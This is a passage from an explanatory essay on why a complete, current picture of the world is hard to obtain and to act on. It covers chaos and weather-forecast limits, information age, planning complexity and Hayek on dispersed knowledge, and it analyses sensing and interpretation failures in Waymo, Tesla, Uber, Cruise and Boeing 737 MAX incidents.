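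An action has its effects later, so a system needs to know how the world will change as well as how it is now. In a *chaotic* system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error starts at e₀ and doubles every D days, then after t days it is e₀ × 2^(t/D). The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some tolerable limit E, which happens at

t = D × log₂(E ÷ e₀)

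Instruments ten times as precise divide e₀ by ten, which lengthens the forecast by D × log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doubling times. If errors double every two days, each tenfold improvement adds 6.6 days. If the starting error is a hundredth of the limit, the forecast lasts 13.3 days. Doubling that to 26.6 days requires instruments a hundred times as precise, and doubling it again requires instruments ten thousand times as precise as those.

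Expense soon makes a complete picture impractical, and physics also limits how accurate it can be, as Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. They ask whether an AI with unlimited computing power and memory, but still bound by the laws of physics, could match the intellect that Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, which knows every force and every position, so that "nothing would be uncertain". They answer that exact starting data might allow exact predictions, but if the data contain even tiny errors, the predictions do not stay accurate for long. Better instruments can remove some of the error, but not the quantum uncertainty that Heisenberg's principle implies at the scale of atoms. An error the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, grows to a metre in 33 doublings. That takes about a month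 if errors double every day, and about half a minute if they double every second.

Some things about a chaotic system stay predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but past Julys give a good estimate of the month's average. Heninger and Johnson add that even averages can't be predicted for some systems, because their long-run statistics also shift unpredictably. They suspect that parts of human behaviour are unpredictable for this sort of reason, since single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. They consider it an open question whether the brain as a whole does.

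A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that the essay merges the claim that no AI can know everything with the claim that AI has little room to outdo humans. The commenter accepted only the first, and imagined an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at a hundred times human speed and working together through robot bodies. This AI would not be omniscient, but it would be far more capable than humanity is now. Heninger and Johnson do write that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability, so the disagreement is about how much the unpredictable tasks matter.

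Another commenter thought limits on prediction matter less than they seem to, because acting well often doesn't depend on long forecasts. An expert pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where she can still control it, without calculating where it will be in a minute. A third commenter went further and argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer, since a tiny push now has a large effect later. The reply was that this works only for someone who keeps measuring and pushing, and that other people with quicker reactions can cancel the pushes.

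The pinball reply is convincing for any task that allows correction. A car that senses its surroundings every tenth of a second needs a good forecast for only the next few seconds. The reply is less convincing for irreversible decisions, such as releasing a new species into an ecosystem, because long-range unpredictability remains a serious problem there.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

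Weather is probably the most studied chaotic system. The familiar limit of about two weeks on forecasts dates to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days and extrapolated from there (Vonich and Hakim, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, 2025). Edward Lorenz gave a stronger reason for the limit in 1969, which was that errors in small features grow very fast and then spread to larger ones.

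If small errors spread to the large patterns, as Lorenz argued, each tenfold gain in precision might add only half as much forecast time as the one before, for example: 6.6 days, then 3.3, then 1.7. The total would never pass 13.3 days, however good the instruments were. But if small errors hardly affect the large patterns, each tenfold gain adds as much time as the last, and the only limit is the cost of better instruments. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model was too simple to determine the exact limit. In more detailed simulations, it has been about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

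Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. They ran a forecast, compared it with what the atmosphere had done, and calculated which small changes to the starting data would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process many times, starting with a two-day forecast and gradually lengthening it. They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a subset of 61 forecasts that they lengthened to 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. The changes were about as large as the errors forecasters normally make when estimating the state of the atmosphere.

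No forecaster could have used this method at the time, because it requires a record of the weather they wanted to predict. The result also doesn't apply to a storm over a particular town, since this version of GraphCast divides the world into squares about 110 kilometres wide at the equator. But it suggests that, with the right starting data, a model could follow the real atmosphere's large patterns for about a month.

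The changes may have improved the forecasts by compensating for faults in GraphCast rather than by making the starting data more accurate. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same altered data to a different model, Pangu-Weather. At four days, GraphCast's error was down by 62% and Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Part of that gap arises because Pangu-Weather can accept only some of the altered data, but part of it probably comes from GraphCast's faults.

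Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate forecast errors caused by the starting data from those caused by the model. For 36 starting dates, the error over ten days fell by 79% when they adjusted only the data, 76% when they adjusted only the model, and 80% when they adjusted both. Since each adjustment works about equally well, you can't tell from a better forecast whether the data or the model was at fault.

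Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a check. Their program kept a change to the data only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise adjusted GraphCast itself. The data changes alone then cut GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without the check, and cut Pangu-Weather's error by 21%, up from 14%. Much of the apparent improvement in the data had therefore probably been compensating for flaws in GraphCast. The check can't fully separate errors in the data from flaws in the model, because the two models may share some flaws, and a change that makes the data worse could then improve both forecasts. Vonich and Hakim now also doubt their earlier reading of the 30-day result, since some of the tuning may only have fitted chance features of each month.

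*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a preprint on the mathematics of AI forecasting, interprets the two-week limit as a limit on predicting the *full* state of the atmosphere, and suggests that some components can be predicted further ahead. This is plausible, but it depends on the 30-day result, which researchers have so far obtained only with GraphCast. If the interpretation is right, a forecast made a month ahead can cover only some components of the atmosphere.

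In this case, two researchers with a full record of what happened and the freedom to rerun every forecast could not cleanly tell bad data from a bad model. The same difficulty arises outside weather forecasting, when Loosararian and others infer from an AI system's failures that it needs better data.

### How old is the picture?

Information also takes time to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so a system spread over a continent can never know what is happening everywhere at this instant. That delay is unavoidable but short. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, put the round trip across a continent at about 40 milliseconds. Queues can cause much longer delays, which depend on how the system is designed.

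In 2012, Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser analysed how queues affect the *age of information*, which is the time since the source produced the newest update that the receiver has. Their analysis followed work on cars that broadcast their positions to one another. When an update arrives, the age drops to the time that update took to arrive, then rises by one second every second until a newer one arrives. If updates leave every Y seconds and each takes T seconds to arrive, the age varies between T and T + Y, and averages T + Y/2.

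Sending updates more often reduces Y, so it seems that it should always help. But a link can carry only so many messages, and T rises as the link fills up. In Kaul and colleagues' simple queue, updates leave at random moments, take a random time to transmit, and go through one at a time in the order they came. Let m be the number of updates the link can transmit per second on average, and let r be the load, which is the number sent per second divided by m. The average age is

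(1/m) × (1 + 1/r + r²/(1 − r))

The 1/r term is large when updates are rare. The last term is large when the link is nearly full, because fresh updates then wait behind stale ones. For a link that can transmit ten updates a second, the formula gives these ages:

| Updates sent per second | Load | Average age | Distance covered in that time at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 s | 15 m |
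| 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.35 s | 5 m |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.02 s | 14 m |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 10.0 s | 139 m |

The average age is lowest at a load of about 0.53, which leaves the link idle 47% of the time. It is then about 3.5/m, compared with 10.2/m at a load of 0.9. A car that reports its position nine times a second therefore gives other cars a picture about three times as old as it would by reporting just over five times a second, and almost as old as it would by reporting once a second. This explains Luca Verre's complaint that too much data is the bottleneck.

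Engineers can mostly solve this by letting each new update replace any older one still in transmission. The average age in the same model then becomes (1/m) × (1 + 1/r), which keeps falling as the load rises. Yates and colleagues warn that this result depends on transmission times being random in a particular way. If every update takes the same time to transmit, the age is lowest at a load of 1 and then rises without limit, because new updates keep interrupting old ones and hardly any get through.

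How much the age of data matters depends on what the system is observing. A ten-year-old map of a coastline, for example, is usually good enough to plan a drive. In the control problems that Yates and colleagues describe, the error from old data levels off if the thing observed is stable, but grows exponentially with age if it is unstable. Faster links reduce delay but don't correct wrong data, such as the entry for the Minab school.

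### Planning with all the facts in hand

Suppose a system did have a complete and current picture. It would still have to work out what to do, and here full observation helps a great deal, at least at first. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis compared planning with and without sight of the state. If the system sees the state at every step, a computer can find the best plan in a time that grows fairly gently as states are added. If the system receives only observations, the problem is much harder. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of the field, describes it as exponentially hard in both the number of states and the number of steps. (Strictly, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*. Every known method takes exponentially long on the worst cases, but nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible.)

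Planning is difficult because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps, as the tiger problem shows. The agent has three actions and two possible readings at each step, and a full plan must specify an action for every sequence of readings. There are 27 such plans for two steps, 2,187 for three, about 14 million for four and more than 600 trillion for five. Good algorithms discard most plans without examining them, but no known shortcut works on every problem.

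Planning with no final step is harder. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that it is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan reaches a given score. When later rewards count for less, however, an algorithm can in principle find an approximately best plan, although *Decision-Theoretic Planning* claims that this is undecidable too. Suppose the system can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step's reward counts for 5% less than the one before. All the rewards after the first 149 steps then add up to less than 0.01, so a planner can ignore them and still come within 0.01 of the best score. The calculation may still take hopelessly long.

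Limiting the system to a small memory reduces the number of possible plans, but the problem remains hard. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) concerns whether such a system can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. As the title indicates, this problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case.

Hidden facts make planning much harder, but even a planner with complete perception would face a huge number of possible states. Twenty parked vans, each with or without a child behind it, already make about a million states. Three hundred yes-or-no facts make about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer can go through that many one by one, even if each state adds little work. A planner has to use a compact description instead, such as a list of facts and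 the effect of each action on them.

Planning from a compact description is hard even when nothing is hidden. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* reports that it is PSPACE-complete when the starting state is known and every action has a predictable result. It is still NP-complete when each action depends on only one fact and changes only one. When actions have random results, any general method must take exponential time on some problems, even if the system sees every state it passes through.

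Both players in a chess game see the whole board, yet one of them still makes a losing move. This is stronger evidence than the example of the financial traders that a complete picture isn't enough to act well, because chess players want opposite results and the rules determine who blundered.

These are worst-case results, and many real problems are far easier. Chess programs beat the best human players even though no one has worked out perfect play. Complexity can prevent a system, even in principle, from making *perfect* use of a complete picture, but making good use of one often takes only enough time and computing power.

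### A world that includes the observer

A system's own answers are part of the world it observes, and so are the answers of other systems observing it. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, worked out some consequences of this in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He defines an *inference device* as anything that can be set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, which includes instruments that observe, programs that predict and memories of the past. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler version of the theory.

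Suppose someone asks a device whether its answer to this question will be "no". Whether it answers "yes" or "no", it will be wrong. The answer is a physical event, such as a light coming on, so it is as much a part of the state of the world as the position of a car. For every device, then, there is at least one fact that it cannot be sure of getting right. Adding a second device to handle that question doesn't help, because the two together count as a single device, which has its own question that it cannot answer correctly. Wolpert's proof holds without chaos or quantum physics, even in a deterministic universe with a finite number of states and for a device with unlimited computing power.

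It can also be impossible for two devices to both predict each other correctly. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice is answering "yes", and Alice is asked whether Bob is *not* answering "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. Wolpert proves that in any group of devices that can be set up independently, at most one can infer all the others. Two opposing armies therefore can't both be guaranteed a complete picture if that picture has to include the enemy's predictions.

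Wolpert's result rules out a literally complete picture by logic alone, but it has few practical consequences. The proofs, which he describes as almost trivial, show that a device cannot be *guaranteed* right about certain rather contrived facts. It can still be right about nearly everything that matters for a task, such as, for a car, whether there is a child behind a van. Wolpert also rejects the idea that a prediction can never account for its own effects, because control engineers routinely make predictions that do. For example, a navigation app that sends drivers down an empty road can allow for the traffic its advice will cause.

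### Knowledge that nobody has collected

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued against economists who believed a central planner could run an economy. He wrote that much of the knowledge a planner would need concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", and is scattered among millions of people who each have a small part of it. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty. Official statistics lose such detail because they lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the person on the spot.

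Hayek thought prices solve much of the problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. If he was right, millions of people can act reasonably well by relying largely on a few prices, which counts against the claim that acting well requires a complete picture.

Hayek and his followers later added that much knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people have it as a skill and cannot put it into words. They also argued that people create some knowledge by acting, a point Hayek pressed in his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. Until firms compete to sell something, nobody knows what it costs to make well or who wants it.

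The obvious objection is that Hayek wrote before modern computers. The Polish economist Oskar Lange made an early version of it in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), arguing that a computer could solve a planner's equations faster than a market could. But he did not really address Hayek's main worry, which was how the planner would get the numbers to put into the equations. Modern data collection is a better answer. Large ships now broadcast their positions, warehouses scan every parcel, and phones report how fast traffic is moving. The half-empty ship is probably in somebody's database, and Ellison's plan to pool government data depends on this kind of data collection.

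The reply works well against the claim that knowledge is local. Many local facts can be collected, given money and usually some surveillance. The reply works less well against the claim that knowledge is tacit. Engineers can train a model on thousands of recordings of skilled work without anyone putting the skill into words, but this captures only what the recordings contain. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient smells or feels wrong, and hospital records seldom include either.

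Collecting more data is least effective at answering the argument that people create knowledge by acting. A café owner who wants to know whether a street will support a second café can improve her guess by studying rents, footfall and card payments. But the customers may not know whether they would go there, so the answer is not yet in any database, and she finds out by opening the café. An AI planner might run such trials more cheaply, but it would still have to start them without knowing the results.

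## What have automated vehicles and aircraft shown about missing and faulty sensing?

Like the café owner, a company that builds self-driving cars learns some things only once it is operating. When one of its cars crashes or repeatedly breaks a traffic law, US regulators often require a written account. These accounts show, at least roughly, where the loop of sensing, believing, choosing and acting failed. Sometimes the sensors miss the hazard, or they degrade without the system detecting it. Other times the software misreads good data, or recognises the hazard and still picks the wrong action. An extra sensor may well help when a car misses something, but it does little for a car that detects floodwater and drives into it.

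### Hazards that the car missed

In January 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a child who had come out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact.

This is almost exactly the case of the parked van. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, but none of these can see through an SUV, so adding more of them would have gained little. The car's speed mattered more. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, slightly less than 16². If the car braked steadily, it could have stopped in the same distance from a starting speed just below 16 mph. This estimate is rough and relies on Waymo's own figures. Two federal agencies are still investigating: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle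 safety, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025. Their software sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo fixed the problem with a software update, so the sensors were presumably already picking up something from the chains that the software failed to use. When a regulator writes that a car "failed to detect" an object, the readings may have been missing or the software may have ignored them, and only missing readings call for a new sensor.

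### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. It senses the road through cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a form of *degradation detection*, a system's check on whether its own sensing has become unreliable. If low sun blinds the cameras, the check should detect this and warn the driver in time.

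NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

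NHTSA alleges that the car's check failed to detect that the cameras were degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. It is not arguing that a camera should see through fog. If the allegation is right, the car was missing information about the state of its own cameras as well as about the road. Without a warning, a driver has little reason to take over.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to its degradation check. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and the estimate implies that most of the nine would have happened anyway.

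The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling stopped it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have caused under-reporting for part of the period.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, one of which concerns "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier. The agency writes in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing, and asks for related emails, test records and safety assessments. The document's contents aren't public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

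NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It wants to know how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver. The agency asks whether various public claims are accurate, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post saying that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

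NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. Any check of this kind faces this hard trade-off. When a hazard is rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even if the check is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that blinding glare occurs in one of every thousand minutes of driving, and the check catches 99% of those minutes but also goes off in 1% of ordinary ones. The driver then gets about ten false alarms for every true one and may learn to ignore them all. Making the alert quieter would annoy drivers less, but they would also be more likely to miss it.

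Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", to 23 September. Some answers may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire earlier response. NHTSA has not established a defect. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still listed the case as an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

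### One vane on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when its *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. A wing at too steep an angle stops producing enough lift. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not trained on data, but like an AI system, it acted on what it sensed. Two vanes, one on each side of the nose, measured the angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

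On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the angle-of-attack vane supplying MCAS, the flight-control software, read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had miscalibrated the vane. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew countered it more than twenty times before losing control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, one vane's reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the other stayed near 15. The plane crashed, killing 157 people.

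The Lion Air error was sensor bias, so averaging more readings from the same vane would not have helped. Averaging readings from both vanes would still have left an error of about 10 degrees. But comparing the two vanes already on the aircraft would have exposed the fault in both accidents. Boeing had intended a cockpit warning to appear when the vanes disagreed, but it didn't work on most of the fleet because the software tied it to an optional display.

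According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 review of the aircraft, the redesigned MCAS compares the vanes and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Comparing two vanes can't show which one is right, but detecting that one is wrong is enough because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS for the rest of the flight.

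### Good readings, wrong interpretation

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, shows that the sensors worked. They first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. A car braking hard from that speed can stop in about 30 metres.

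| Seconds before impact | How the software treated her |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Sometimes a vehicle, sometimes an unknown object |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not moving |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | The car begins to slow down and sounds an alarm |

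Each time the software changed its classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Without an object's past positions, the software could only treat it as stationary or assume it would follow its lane. The robot in the row of four squares located itself by combining several ambiguous readings, but Uber's software discarded the readings that would have let it work out her path in a similar way. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

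Uber deliberately built in the one-second gap near the end of the table because it had found that its software raised many false alarms. When the car detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second while the system checked the danger or the human operator took over. The operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

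Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. In this simulation, the software identified the victim as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is close to an ideal test of whether missing information caused the crash, since the observations were the same and only the software had changed. However, the result deserves some suspicion because Uber was testing its own improved product.

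Another simulation in the NTSB report supports the same conclusion. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off while its software was driving. Volvo estimated that this simpler system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's possible movements, and would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The crash that led Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, to stop its driverless service is harder to classify. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

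In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel published the findings of its investigation for Cruise's directors, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. The sensors had a poor view of the woman under the car, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified them as part of a person. Exponent added that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

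A camera beneath the car might have prevented the dragging, so missing information is part of the explanation. But the software could also have been more cautious given the information it had. The car had just hit something it couldn't identify, and staying still would have been acceptable in nearly every possible situation.

Some of Waymo's freeway incidents are also failures of interpretation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Later that year, a Waymo car tried to overtake a California police car that had its lights on and was weaving across the lanes to slow traffic. Knowing to hang back did not require a better view of the police car. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*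 that a driver who has never seen this manoeuvre is confused too, but will usually hang back.

### The hazard recognised, and the wrong action

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

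The water's depth was hidden from the car, since a camera or lidar aimed at muddy water mostly detects the surface. A depth gauge beside the road might have shown it. But the car had enough information to doubt that it could get through, and stopping would have delayed the trip by a few minutes. A system that weighs outcomes by their probability, as in the tiger problem, would have stopped unless it was nearly certain that the water was shallow. The car slowed down, which suggests that its software took the water into account but gave it too little weight, though the recall report doesn't explain how the car reached its decision.

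As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its cars' *operating conditions*, which are the places, weather and situations in which a system is approved to act. It kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This remedy relied on outside information, such as weather reports, and left the cars' sensors unchanged.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane and entered an active construction zone. The recall report gives the cause as wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. This wording leaves unclear how many of the cars made a bad choice and how many misread the scene. Waymo addressed both problems with new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be in one. It also gave the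 system more information by improving how it identifies planned closures in advance. Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June.

The return to freeway driving lasted less than five months. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The June software had not solved the problem. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed a new recall, apparently for its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, but it had not finished a remedy.

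Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives an account of the filing. On 8 May an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that something temporarily obstructed the officer. (A crash report to NHTSA describes what is probably the same collision, in Austin, at 8 mph and with no reported injuries.)

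The car lost sight of the officer, which a taller sensor or a second viewpoint might have prevented. It then relied on what was visible at that moment, in effect treating "no officer seen" as "no officer". A driver who loses sight of an officer for a few seconds assumes the order to stop still applies, and the car should have done the same until it had new evidence. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November.

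The clearest example of a wrong action after a correct observation involves school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights were off. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

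Companies write their own recall reports, usually in a few lines, so the reports are weak evidence about exactly what went wrong in the software. The incidents are also rare. In the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, a Waymo spokesperson said the company makes over half a million trips a week.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Musk has defended camera-only driving for years, mainly by arguing that extra sensors create conflicts. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he wrote on X in August 2025. He claimed that this ambiguity increases risk, and that Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to make them safer.

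Blackwell's theorem implies that adding radar to cameras can't hurt an ideal decision-maker, which can always ignore the radar, but Musk's claim is about real software. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, showed a car using both radar and cameras that braked for an overhead bridge because the radar couldn't tell that the bridge was above the road. Tesla's camera-only software did not brake. Tesla's radar was crude, and removing it may well have improved that system.

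False alarms do add up across sensors. Suppose that in fog a camera misses a stopped truck 20% of the time and a radar misses it 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and the car brakes when either one reports a truck, it misses only 2% of trucks. But if the camera causes one needless stop every thousand kilometres and the radar causes five, the car makes about six. Engineers can improve on this rule by weighing each sensor according to the conditions. Musk's argument is strongest against systems that weigh them badly.

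When two sensors disagree, a car doesn't have to trust either one, an option Musk leaves out when he asks which sensor wins. The disagreement shows that at least one sensor is wrong, and the car can respond by slowing down. A system with only cameras gets less of this warning, because the cameras are likely to fail together when the sun is low or dust fills the air. The 737 MAX is an uncomfortable precedent for Musk's position, because its flight-control software used only one of the plane's two vanes and so had no conflicting reading to show that something was wrong.

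Glare barely affects radar, and fog and dust weaken it far less than they weaken a camera. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, although thick fog scatters its beams. These are the conditions in NHTSA's nine crashes. Musk seems to have accepted part of this. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Kuai Keji (快科技), recounts earlier reports that Tesla engineers warned him that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that he overruled them. It adds that he later wrote privately that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar existed. If that is accurate, he objected more to the radar available at the time than to radar itself.

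The better argument for Tesla's approach is that cameras are cheap, so a company can put them in millions of ordinary cars and learn from what they record, which might improve the software more than lidar would. Others defend the approach by pointing out that people drive with their eyes and no radar. That argument is weaker because people also crash in glare and fog, and many slow down when they can't see.

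Musk's 2025 post also claimed that conflicts between sensors kept Waymo's cars from driving on highways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public that November, then withdrew from freeways a year later. The recall reports attribute its trouble there to unrecognised closures and wrong priorities, and don't mention conflicts between sensors. Waymo's record gives Musk some indirect support, because many failures remained after the company had paid for every kind of sensor.

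A fair test would compare the same cars, on the same roads in the same weather, with radar on and off. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any such comparison from before and after the 2021 change, and for the distances at which its sensors detect objects in fog, smoke and glare.

### Taking sensors away on purpose

Experiments can control what a system receives. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. They asked more than 20,000 questions about driving scenes, such as what a nearby car is doing and what the driver should do next. Each model answered with clean images, with 15 kinds of corrupted images (including fog, darkness and lost frames), and with no images.

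The models' scores often hardly changed when the images were removed, though they should have fallen sharply if the models were relying on the images. On questions about what was in the scene, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 35 out of 100 with clean images, about the same with corrupted ones, and about 36 with none. The models were often producing plausible answers from general knowledge and hints in the question. Some of this is due to the test itself, since many of the cars in the scenes are going straight ahead, which is easy to guess.

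The GPT-4o result shows that a system can keep giving fluent answers after it loses its sensing, with nothing in the output to reveal the loss. Anyone who checks only whether the answers sound reasonable will miss the failure. However, GPT-4o is now an old model, and a chatbot that answers questions about photographs is very different from the software in a Tesla.

An earlier experiment is closer to the dispute over cameras and lidar. In *UniBEV* (2023), Wang, Caesar and colleagues built software that finds objects around a car and tested it with both cameras and lidar, with lidar only, and with cameras only. They scored it by mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how reliably a detector finds and locates objects. Averaged over the three conditions, their system scored 52.5, while BEVFusion, a well-known older design, scored 43.5. Both were tested with the same sensors, so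 the nine-point gap comes from how each design used the sensors available. However, the score measures detection on recorded drives, so missing a parked car in the next street lowers it even though that car would rarely change what the driver should do.

### Which of these failures would better sensing have prevented?

The Tesla crashes are the best candidates for crashes that another sensor could have prevented. Radar would probably have detected some of the vehicles that FSD lost track of or never detected, because glare and dust barely affect it, but nobody outside Tesla can check this against the nine crashes. A working degradation check might also have prevented some of them without an added sensor, if it had warned the drivers earlier and they had responded. In the Cruise case, either a view beneath the car or a rule to stay still after an unexplained impact could have prevented the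 dragging.

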